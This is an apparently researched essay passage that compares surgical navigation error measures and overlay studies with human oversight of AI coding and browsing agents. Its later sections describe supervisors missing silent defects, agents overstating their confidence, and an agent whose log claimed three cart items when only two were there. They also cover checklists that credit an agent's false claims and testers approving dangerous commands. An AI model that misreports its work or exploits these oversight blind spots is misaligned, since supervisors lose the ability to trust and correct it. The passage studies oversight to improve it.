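Measurements in patients are consistent with the theory, although the best recent example is a weak test of it. In *Real-time surgical navigation for intraoperative lymph node localization*, Hiep, Heerink and colleagues (2026) used ultrasound to align CT scans with the pelvic bones of 20 patients. The mean FRE was 1.0 mm. The median TRE at 39 lymph nodes was 0.8 mm, but at a quarter of the nodes it was about 3 mm or more. They found no correlation between the two errors, but FRE varied so little between patients (standard deviation 0.2 mm) that a real correlation would have been hard to detect.

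An experiment on a donated head better shows how far FRE can be from the error at the target. For *Novel microscope-based visual display and nasopharyngeal registration for auditory brainstem implantation*, Regodić, Freyschlag and colleagues (2021) placed four markers on a stent behind the nose and measured the error at screws in the skull near the ears. FRE was 0.53 mm for the operation on the left side and 0.44 mm for the right. The average error at the screws was roughly five to seven times as large, at 2.6 mm on the left and 2.9 mm on the right. Only six screws were usable, and one of those was loose, but the formula predicts such a gap when markers sit close together and the target lies outside them.

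### What a high FRE can still catch

Fitzpatrick's proof assumes that FLE stays at its usual level. A gross mistake raises FLE, and FRE normally rises with it. In the example with markers 100 mm apart, touching two markers in the wrong order would raise FRE from 0.7 mm to about 71 mm. Knocking one marker 10 mm out of place would raise it to roughly 3.5 mm, well above anything chance would produce.

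This is a good reason to keep FRE on the screen as an alarm. The planning tool in *BrainStereo* displays the fitting error live so that users can adjust their points when it exceeds 1 mm. *Fiducial registration error as a statistical process control metric in image-guidance radiotherapy* (Ung and Wee, 2011) applies an idea from factory quality control, in which staff watch a number for departures from its normal range. Engineers can also average FRE over many registrations, estimate FLE from that average, and then use FLE to predict TRE.

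Fiducial registration error (FRE) does not reveal mistakes that affect all the markers alike. Suppose the scalp slides after the scan and carries all four markers 4 mm in the same direction. The markers still fit the scan equally well, so FRE stays at about 0.7 mm even though the target is 4 mm off. FRE also describes the fit only at the moment of registration. Stieglitz and colleagues measured further losses of accuracy after draping and opening the skull, but the original FRE would not have changed. Surgeons also check the alignment by eye, but that depends on how well they can judge it.

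### Displaying the expected error at the target

A system can calculate the expected TRE from an estimate of FLE and the marker positions, and show that instead. In *Visual display for surgical targeting*, Regodić, Bárdosi and colleagues (2021) displayed it in the eyepieces of a surgical microscope as ellipses around the instrument's tip and the target. Each ellipse marks the area that should contain the true position 95% of the time, so the surgeon can see how uncertain each position is.

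In the study, 14 people used the display to find hidden targets in Lego models. They were faster and more accurate than with ordinary cross-sectional images. But the new display also had simple symbols for direction and depth, which probably explain much of the improvement, and the study did not test the ellipses separately.

In the experiment on the donated head, the average predicted error at the screws was 3.4 mm on the left and 3.8 mm on the right, while the measured errors were 2.6 and 2.9 mm. The predictions overestimated the error but were much closer to it than an FRE of half a millimetre.

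Such a prediction can only be as accurate as the FLE that engineers enter. Regodić and colleagues used 0.1 mm for the scan and, from the manufacturer's manual, 0.7 mm for the tracker. In the right-side operation, the markers moved by an average of 1.3 mm, which the prediction had not allowed for. An ellipse calculated this way would also stay the same size if the brain sank or someone knocked the reference frame. According to *Estimating FLEimage distributions of manual fiducial localization in CT images*, developers usually test prediction methods in simulations, where the assumptions about error hold automatically.

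### Passing tests

For a coding agent, the closest counterpart to a low FRE is a report that all tests pass. A test checks whether the program gives the expected answer on one chosen input, much as a marker checks alignment at one chosen point, but the supervisor needs the program to work on other inputs too. This structural similarity does not show that passing tests mislead supervisors in practice.

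FRE has a known error theory, which lets an engineer calculate the expected error at a target and state the assumptions behind the figure. Ordinary software tests have no comparable theory. No measure of distance between a tested and an untested input corresponds to d or f, and program errors are rarely small random deviations. A single wrong character can leave the output correct for a thousand inputs and completely wrong for one. If testers drew their inputs at random from real use, 300 passes in a row would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. But programmers usually choose tests by hand, and an agent may have written some of them.

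*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice errors that automatic checks miss. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it passed the automatic checks but contained a silent defect. In the remaining two, the failure was visible because the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem.

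Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass the checks before they could move on. The instructions warned all participants, including any who went on to accept a silent defect, that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

Of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, participants fixed 28. Their success depended heavily on the task.

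| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that follow one another directly | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List attendance by class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Show the status of gym machines | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps the first request in the file instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
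| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants' confidence hardly varied, while the success rate ranged from 8% to 75%. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it.

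In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory check, but often what they did could not have exposed the defect. In 23 cases they only reran a supplied example or asked the agent to check its work in general terms. In the billing task, for example, the code ignores refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Choosing that test is much like placing markers near the tumour, although a supervisor has no formula for finding the equivalent place in a program.

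In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect. In five of those they saw the evidence without recognising what it meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to repair it. Skill in Python helped, with beginners fixing 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

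Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of that difference may be time spent repairing the code. Time alone was not enough. Only one person solved the class-times task, which took 8.7 minutes on average, while most people solved the billing task, which took 6.1, so how participants used the time probably mattered more than how long they took.

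A recent visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. This is the least certain result in the study, because only six people had the tasks in that order and the tasks differed in difficulty. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty (p = 0.02). If the result holds up, supervisors may be least alert after a run of good work, when they least expect a silent error.

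Between the two halves of the study, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They checked no more often than before, but they aimed their checks better and understood the results better. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. Mean confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

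The tasks were short, the researchers planted the errors, and nothing serious depended on the outcome. One participant said the low stakes were a reason not to try harder. The 61% miss rate is therefore not an estimate for professional work. It is more troubling that participants' confidence was not connected to their success, since they knew the checks were incomplete.

### Stated confidence

A supervisor can also ask an agent how likely its work is to be correct. The agent's ratings can be useful in two ways. They may be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the work rated 90% turns out to be correct. They may also discriminate, meaning that correct work gets higher ratings than faulty work.

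Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured both on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of substantial changes to real software. After an agent proposed a change, a second agent running the same model examined it and estimated the probability that it was correct. In the table, discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 50%.

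| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

All three models were badly overconfident, but their poor discrimination is the bigger problem. Anyone with a record of past results can correct overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical correction reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But such a correction does not change how the tasks are ranked, so the corrected estimates would be close to 35% for almost everything. A supervisor would know the model's average success rate but still not know which change to inspect. FRE has the same limitation. Engineers can use its average over many registrations to help estimate the system's FLE, but they cannot infer a patient's TRE from that patient's FRE. This limitation has been proven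 for FRE, whereas for agents it was measured on particular models and could improve.

Estimates made before any work began distinguished successes from failures slightly better for all three models, although the differences were not statistically significant. In one task, which concerned a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before seeing a solution and named the main risk, which was finding the exact name of a setting. After reading a plausible solution, it estimated 82%, but the solution failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a coherent-looking change draws attention away from the difficulty of the task.

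Estimates made during the work did not predict success any better. Confidence fell as the task went on in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate helped more. The share of failed changes that received an estimate of 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell equally for good and bad work. For Gemini and Claude, it fell more for the failures, which is what a supervisor would want, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Looking for bugs first also raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

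These reviewers could read the code but not run it, and the models date from late 2025. Kaddour and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Barkan and colleagues, which also found that every model tested overestimated its success on coding tasks. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their success before attempting command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with openly available weights, overestimated its success by 13 and 15 percentage points on two sets of tasks. Two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points.

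On one task in that study, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, close to its prediction, while Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32. A supervisor who saw only the predictions could not have told the two models apart.

Several groups are trying to get better estimates from evidence other than the model's own opinion of the finished work. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes that the percentage an agent attaches to each action should equal the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. Judging each step separately would not work, because long tasks have many acceptable routes.

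*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) trains a simple predictor on confidence signals collected over an agent's entire run. The predictor beat other methods in calibration and discrimination on eight benchmarks. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) uses the numerical values inside the model as it chooses its actions. In three families of fairly small models, these values predicted success better than signals taken from the model's text. Like displays of expected TRE, both methods replace a convenient number with an estimate of the error that matters. The accuracy of all these estimates depends on whether new cases resemble those the estimate was based on.

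## Augmented-reality overlays and what surgeons failed to notice

An augmented-reality overlay puts navigation directly into the surgeon's view of the patient. For example, the software may mark the image from a surgical camera with the outline of an artery that runs behind the bone. The surgeon no longer has to look back and forth between the patient and a separate screen, but the overlay may hold their attention so firmly that they miss other things in the same image.

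Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while attending to another task. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known video in which about half of the viewers who count basketball passes miss a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. The review also describes an experiment by Drew and colleagues in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. Twenty of them missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and more than half of those who missed it had looked directly at it.

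### Two experiments with an endoscope

In 2013, Dixon and colleagues asked 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees to steer an endoscope, a thin camera, to a target in a model cadaver. Seventeen saw the standard camera picture, and the other 15 saw it with outlines of structures such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves. The experimenters had also arranged two surprises unrelated to steering: a screw, and an optic nerve that hung into the sinus. Afterwards they asked participants four questions, starting with whether they had noticed anything unusual and ending with whether they had noticed a screw.

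According to Hults and colleagues, the overlay group steered more accurately, but only 1 of its 15 members noticed either surprise, compared with 12 of the 17 people with the standard view. If the display made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about three times in 10,000. Nobody who used the overlay noticed that an optic nerve was out of place, even though optic nerves were among the structures it outlined.

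This comparison could not show whether the guidance itself distracted people or the trouble came from drawing it on top of the picture. Dixon and colleagues separated the two in a 2014 experiment. All 50 participants had navigation guidance, but half saw it drawn on the endoscope picture and half saw it on a second monitor next to an ordinary endoscope picture.

| Experiment and display | Noticed the screw | Noticed the nerve |
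|---|---|---|
| 2013, no guidance | 7 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
| 2013, overlay | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 2014, guidance on a second monitor | 15 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| 2014, overlay | 8 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

More people noticed the screw when the guidance was on a second monitor, but with groups this size, chance alone would produce such a gap about 9% of the time. Only one of the 50 noticed the nerve, possibly because it stood out less than it had in 2013. The overlay did not improve steering this time, presumably because both groups had the same information.

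### Guidance on a separate screen, and workload

Marcus and colleagues (2015) tested five groups of ten medical students and junior doctors, none of whom had used an endoscope before. The participants used a probe to look for an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, inside a model head. The unexpected object was a surgical clip. Hults and colleagues report how many in each group noticed it.

| Guidance | Noticed the clip |
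|---|---|
| None | 9 of 10 |
| Three views of the brain on a separate screen | 4 of 10 |
| Solid overlay, always on | 2 of 10 |
| Wire-mesh overlay, always on | 4 of 10 |
| Partly transparent overlay, shown on demand | 4 of 10 |

Every kind of guidance made people faster and more precise, but people with each kind were also less likely to notice the clip. Only 14 of the 40 people with guidance saw it, and a difference this large from the unguided group would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. The groups are too small to rank the four kinds of guidance. Still, people with the ordinary separate screen did no better at noticing the clip than people with most of the overlays. Following guidance therefore seems to use up attention wherever the guidance appears. If only overlays had this effect, people with a separate screen should have noticed the clip about as often as people with no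 guidance.

Hughes-Hallett and colleagues (2015) found no effect of overlays on what surgeons noticed. They showed 73 surgeons and surgical residents a video of an operation with a solid overlay, a wireframe overlay or none. A swab was visible near the edge of the picture and a suture in the centre. Seven of 24 people noticed the swab without an overlay, 7 of 24 with the wireframe and 5 of 25 with the solid one. Workload had a much larger effect. Only 3 of the 39 participants who had to count the movements of two instruments noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who simply watched. About 90% noticed the suture, whether or not they were counting.

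The team attributes this to the extra work that came with overlays in the earlier experiments. Dixon's participants had to keep a tracked probe and a reference arc in the tracking camera's line of sight while they steered. The task may also have mattered, since the overlay did not help people watching a video count, and so they had no reason to follow it. On either explanation, people miss more when they are busy using an overlay to steer an instrument, and graphics on the screen are not enough on their own to cause this.

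### A perfectly aligned overlay

In a real patient, an overlay is always somewhat misaligned, so if surgeons did worse with one, the cause could be the misalignment or the overlay's effect on attention. In *Perfect registration leads to imperfect performance* (2019), Dilley and colleagues ruled out misalignment by using a simulator for keyhole removal of the gallbladder. The computer draws both the patient and the overlay, so it can align them exactly.

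Thirty-six experienced surgeons each performed one simulated operation as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a perfect overlay, to guidance images shown beside the operating view but not aligned with it, or to no guidance, and each surgeon performed three more operations. The measures included perforations, serious complications, the number of movements, the distance the instruments travelled, the time taken and the surgeons' own ratings of workload.

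Both guided groups caused fewer perforations and serious complications than the unguided group. The side-by-side group caused the fewest, significantly fewer than the overlay group, and moved its instruments the least. The overlay group was the slowest at dissecting Calot's triangle, the area where the surgeon has to identify a duct and an artery before cutting them. Surgeons found the overlay more distracting than the side-by-side images.

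The overlay was correctly aligned, so misalignment cannot explain why it did worse than the side-by-side images. Distraction is the most likely cause, and the ratings support it, though the graphics may also have covered tissue or confused the surgeons' sense of depth. Surgeons who must match an unaligned image to the anatomy themselves may look at the anatomy more carefully, but the experiment did not test that. Dilley and colleagues found even the distracting overlay safer than no guidance, so the results are not a reason to abandon guidance.

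Overlays can help surgeons a great deal with the structures they display. In *Phantom study on surgical performance in augmented reality laparoscopy* (2022), Heiliger, Heiliger and colleagues asked six surgical residents to cut through artificial tissue to a target on a 3D-printed blood vessel. The residents removed an average of 8.9 g and 11.7 g of tissue with two versions of an overlay, and 32.5 g without one, even though they all did the run without an overlay last, when they had the most practice. A second screen showed the plain camera picture throughout. The task contained no surprises, so a resident could pay attention only to the drawn vessel without doing worse.

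### How well the noticing results hold up

Hults and colleagues criticize all four experiments on noticing. They object partly to the term "inattentional blindness", which applies only when people miss something they had no reason to expect. All but Marcus's team used two objects at once, and someone who has spotted the screw may start looking for other oddities, which makes the second object easier to find. Two objects also give people two chances to notice something.

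Dixon's 2013 figures show little sign that noticing one object led people to notice the other. Of the 17 people with the standard view, seven noticed the screw, seven noticed the nerve and 12 noticed at least one, so only two noticed both. About three would have noticed both if the two discoveries were unrelated. This is weak evidence because the group was small. But both groups faced the same two objects, so it is hard to see how using two objects could have created the gap between 12 of 17 people with the standard view and 1 of 15 with the overlay.

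The scoring is a more serious problem. Dixon's teams asked four questions but did not specify which one decided whether a person had noticed. In the 2013 study, only 4 of the 32 participants reported anything unusual when asked the open question, but 13 counted as having noticed an object once the questions became specific. Some may have remembered the screw only when prompted, and others may have said yes to please the questioner. Marcus's team reported only that it had prompted participants. The percentages are therefore unreliable estimates of how often surgeons miss things, though comparisons between groups who answered the same questions are less affected.

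The samples are too small to support finer conclusions, such as whether experienced surgeons notice more or which overlay is safest. The best-supported finding is that people who used guidance missed things that people without it noticed, because it appeared in two experiments with different tasks, participants and objects. It is still unclear whether an overlay is worse than a separate screen, since Dixon's second experiment suggests that it is and Marcus's does not.

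The kind of attention that failed may matter for prevention, though it makes no difference to a patient with a screw left in the sinus. Hults and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 74 samples that found little connection between standard measures of cognitive ability and noticing unexpected objects. If that holds in surgery, hospitals cannot solve the problem by choosing more attentive people. The review suggests adding a second reviewer with a different task, for whom the object would be relevant or at least less surprising.

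### When a cue points to the wrong place

An overlay can also direct attention to the wrong thing. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 56 students search a room for one of 48 objects made of toy blocks. The students wore a headset that could draw graphics over the room. They studied a picture of the target for five seconds and then searched with no help, with an arrow pointing at the target, with a small map, or with the picture still in view.

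For half the students, the cues failed in 17% of the searches. In those searches, a similar object had replaced the target, so the right answer was to report the target as not present. These students knew that the cues might be unreliable.

With the arrow, students gave the right answer in 89% of searches when the cue was right and 13% when it was wrong. With the picture, the figures were 80% and 43%. Students who followed a wrong arrow took 11 seconds on average, while those who overruled it took 41, since they then had the whole room to search.

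With two wrong cues in every 12, these rates average about 76% for the arrow and 74% for the picture, both better than the 65% that students achieved without help. Someone who looked only at these averages would choose the arrow and miss that it failed almost completely whenever it was wrong.

The comparison is not quite fair to the arrow, because on the failed trials the arrow pointed at the wrong object while the picture still correctly showed the target and gave students something to check against. Warden and colleagues describe a cleaner, earlier test by Yeh and colleagues, in which soldiers received cues to possible enemy targets, either as an arrow in a headset or on a hand-held display. The cues were right 85% of the time. The headset helped more than the hand-held display when the cue was right and did more harm when it was wrong. It also made soldiers less likely to detect other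 dangerous targets that had no cue.

### Keeping the surgeon's eyes on the patient

A separate monitor also has a drawback, because the surgeon must look away from the patient to read it. *A Wearable Navigation Display can Improve Attentiveness to the Surgical Field* (2016) measured this drawback with 12 people without surgical experience. They followed navigation graphics to position a tool on a plastic thighbone, and pressed a button whenever lights in the bone came on. The lights brightened over three seconds so that a sudden flash would not attract attention.

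People took 3.8 seconds on average to respond when the graphics were on a monitor 1.5 metres away, 2.6 seconds with a small display worn just above one eye, and 2.2 seconds with a display in front of the eye. They were slightly less accurate with the wearable displays, with the average position error rising from 0.3 to 0.4 mm and the angle error from 1.6 to 2.1 degrees.

This result and Dixon's can both be right, though they seem opposed. The participants here knew that the lights would come on and were watching for them, so keeping their eyes near the bone helped, whereas nobody in Dixon's study was watching for the screw. The wearable display also did not align its graphics with the bone, so it was closer to a small monitor that moved with the head than to an outline drawn on the anatomy. Studies of pilots fit this explanation. Hults and colleagues report that pilots with head-mounted augmented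 displays kept more closely to their flight path but were more likely to miss critical unexpected events.

### What plays the part of the overlay for an agent

People who supervise AI agents also use displays that highlight selected information. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an experimental interface for agents that use a web browser. It shows action histories, progress bars, status indicators and notifications, and lets people edit the agent's plan before it starts. Coding tools highlight the lines an agent has changed. Like an outline of an artery, these features help people find what the designers expected them to need.

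In the surgical experiments, the screw or clip was visible whether or not the person had an overlay. A supervisor of an AI agent, however, usually sees only the agent's summary and has to open a file or web page to see the work itself. A supervisor who misses an error because they never opened the file has not overlooked something in view. The surgical results therefore apply most directly where the evidence is already on the screen, for example when a live browser window sits beside the agent's log.

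A summary also tends to include a judgement, such as a check mark beside a completed step, which makes it more like the arrow in the headset than an anatomical outline. A wrong check mark could do as much harm as a wrong arrow. This is an inference from visual search, and supervising an agent involves much more reading and reasoning than finding a block in a room.

### Experiments with agents' summaries

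There is little direct evidence on agents. A counterpart to Dixon's experiment would put an unrelated problem in plain view, such as another customer's records in the browser window, and compare how often supervisors with and without a progress view notice it. The closest studies compare different ways of presenting an agent's work.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. In another task, the agent recorded in its log that it had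 put three items in a shopping cart. The browser showed only two, but the participant read the log and believed it. This single incident is the closest parallel to the unnoticed screw, because the error was visible in the browser.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the text and 15 of 23 with the checklist. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart showed little except the process, which may be why it did worst. But each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The checklist also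 took the most time.

The last study combined the checklist with the full log and linked each requirement to the matching text and screenshots. Twelve new participants used both this version and the original, with the tasks balanced between the two interfaces. The number of wrong answers accepted can be calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| Measure | Original interface | New interface |
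|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface saved time but did not help people catch more errors, and they were more confident when they were wrong. Because so few people took part, the size of the increase in confidence is very uncertain, with plausible values reaching almost to zero. High confidence was also common among people who missed silent defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

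The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed. The researchers had filled in the checklist from the agent's account, so a requirement received a check mark even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Participants often verified what was easy to check, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. This is consistent with the display steering their attention, but the study did not record where they looked.

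Research on code review gives indirect evidence about attention. In an experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), programmers who received an automated review focused on the parts of the code it had commented on. Different reviewers of the same program then found less varied kinds of problems. This is a particular concern for teams that rely on several reviewers to catch different things, because the same comments may lead them all to the same lines.

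Labeling work as AI-generated can also redirect reviewers' attention. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written the change. It also cites a study in which programmers who knew that code came from an AI model searched harder and looked back and forth more often between code and comments. So a display that identifies AI work does not always make people less careful.

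In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced developers use GitHub Copilot on unfamiliar software. The developers who most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time testing it themselves. They may have relied on the agent's answers instead of running their own tests, or developers who dislike testing may ask more often. Ten people are too few to tell which explanation is right, and the researchers present the pattern only as a description of this group.

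One possible remedy is to show less by default, as the on-demand overlay did in Marcus's experiment. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a company's trial of showing AI-written corrections to code reviewers. Reviewers spent 5.5% longer looking at each change, because they felt responsible for checking the AI's correction as well as their colleague's code. When the team collapsed the corrections, so that reviewers saw them only if they chose to, the extra time disappeared. This doesn't show that reviewers caught more faults in their colleagues' code, and in Marcus's experiment people were no more likely to see the clip with the on-demand overlay than with the ordinary navigation screen.

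## Asking people to approve an alignment or a command

People can ignore an overlay or a summary, but at an approval step the system stops and continues only if a person accepts what it shows them. In some image-guided operations, a person accepts or rejects a computed alignment before the surgeon drills into bone. A person using a coding agent makes the same kind of decision when a permission prompt appears for a single command. Experiments show that people do both tasks badly, though probably for different reasons.

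### Judging whether an X-ray matches a CT scan

The registrations described earlier matched points or surfaces in three dimensions. 2D/3D registration matches a flat X-ray taken during surgery to a CT scan. The computer tries a position for the scan, calculates the X-ray that a body in that position would produce, and adjusts the position until the calculated X-ray matches the real one as closely as possible. The method can work without markers, but it sometimes settles on a wrong position. The software can't measure this error during surgery, so one safeguard is to have a person look at the match.

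Some errors are hard to see because an X-ray is a shadow. Suppose the X-ray source is 1,000 mm from the detector, and a bone 100 mm wide lies 700 mm from the source. If the computer places the bone 5 mm too far to one side, the bone's outline on the detector is off by about 7 mm. If it places the bone 5 mm too far along the beam, the error inside the patient is just as large, but each edge of the outline moves by only about half a millimetre.

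In *Visualization in 2D/3D registration matters for assuring technology-assisted image-guided surgery*, Cho, Grupp and colleagues (2023) tested whether a better display would help. At Johns Hopkins University, 22 people judged simulated alignments on 12 X-rays of the pelvis. The plainest display drew the outline from the calculated picture over the real X-ray. Another added circles around places where the two might not match, and a third added arrows from the outline to features that might fit it better.

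People did better than chance with all three displays. Accuracy was highest with the arrows (65.1%) when the team applied one fixed limit for acceptable error, and with the circles (70.4%) when it used a separate limit for each display. Even at 70.4%, people were wrong about three times in ten. Because the best display depended on how the limit was set, the study doesn't settle which kind of help is better.

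A year later, Cho, Taylor and Unberath, in *Misjudging the Machine*, used the same three displays and an eye tracker to record where people look while they make these judgements. Glasses and changes of position spoiled many recordings, so the team excluded 12 of the 22 participants. Among the other ten, more frequent and longer looks at the mismatched parts of the image were associated with smaller errors of judgement (p = 0.016 and 0.022). How widely the gaze spread over the image was not detectably related to those errors. A correlation in ten people can't show that making someone look longer would improve their judgement.

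### Raising the stakes

People might try harder if a mistake seemed to matter. Cho, Wu and colleagues, in *Feeling the Stakes*, tested this in 2025 with university volunteers, who judged alignments of a single vertebra. All practised in an office, and half then judged six more cases there, where accepting an alignment only produced a message on the screen. The others moved to a mock operating room, where each acceptance made a robot arm carrying a surgical wire begin a simulated needle insertion on a draped dummy. The team excluded three of the 21 volunteers because their answers about the setting didn't match the room they had been in, leaving nine in each group.

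| Measure | Office | Mock operating room |
|---|---|---|
| Average clicks | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| "My decision had an impact", out of 5 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 73% |

Volunteers in the mock operating room also said they were more careful, and their workload rose more, but they did not feel more responsible. The groups' accuracy differed by fewer than two of the 54 decisions in each group. With so few people, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 14 percentage points to a gain of about 20, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit from higher stakes. But it shows that people can feel more careful, and click twice as much, without a clear improvement in their decisions.

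### Advice from an AI checker

If people can't judge an alignment reliably, a second program could advise them. Cho, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, trained a neural network to compare the X-ray with the calculated picture and recommend accepting or rejecting the match. The training images came from five cadaver pelvises whose true positions the team knew. The team counted an alignment as good if its average TRE was below 2 mm.

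Five people with engineering backgrounds each judged 12 alignments alone, 12 with the AI's advice, and 12 with the advice and an explanation. The explanation included a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the advice, and showed whether the AI was certain of its answer. The team chose cases in which the AI was right half the time, then weighted the results to reflect how often each kind of case occurred in the full test set.

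| Who decides | Correct decisions, weighted |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% |
| Person with AI advice | 71% |
| Person with AI advice and an explanation | 68% |
| AI alone | 76% |
| Nobody: reject every alignment | 72% |

The last row is calculated from the test set, in which 72% of alignments were bad. Rejecting every alignment would therefore score higher than any of the human conditions, but it would make the system useless. The proportion of bad alignments was high because the team started the computer's search from many random positions, so these percentages do not apply to an operating room.

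The type of error matters more than the total, because a surgical team that wrongly rejects a good alignment can repeat it, but a team that accepts a bad one may put a screw in the wrong place. The AI recommended accepting 41.4% of all alignments, including bad ones that made up 18.8% of all alignments, so about 45% of its recommendations to accept were wrong. Participants did well when the AI's advice was right but often failed to overrule it when it was wrong, even with the explanation. The difference between 71% and 68% means little, because each figure is based on about 60 judgements.

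*Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), a revised version of the study, again found that the AI alone was the most accurate. It also found that people working with the AI had better sensitivity and specificity than "standalone approaches". These measure how often someone judges each kind of case, good or bad, correctly. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two, so a team that beat the AI on both would also be more accurate on the same cases. The improvement must therefore be mainly over people working alone, or come from comparisons that mixed different conditions or cases. Advice reduced participants' workload, and explanations helped them understand the advice but did not significantly change their trust.

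Elsewhere in medicine, AI advice usually helps. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 87 studies that compared people alone with people using AI, and 76 reported positive outcomes. The rise from 55% to 71% fits that pattern. But comparisons with unaided people don't show whether the person improves the AI's decisions, and in the Johns Hopkins study the person seems to have made them slightly worse.

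### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic published the largest experiment on permission prompts in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command could not run even if the tester approved it. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts.

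The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, the AI model that reviews actions in the supervisor's place, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%.

Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic calls the testers' decline approval fatigue, meaning that people who answer many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have worked differently from the start, for example by approving everything quickly.

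Fatigue can't explain the result early in the session, when people were fresh and still missed about 83%. They may have missed so many because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Someone who could lose a year of their own work might read a deletion command more carefully. But paid testers who know someone is evaluating them also have a reason to be careful. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger in a prompt, but a poor estimate of how often developers miss one at work.

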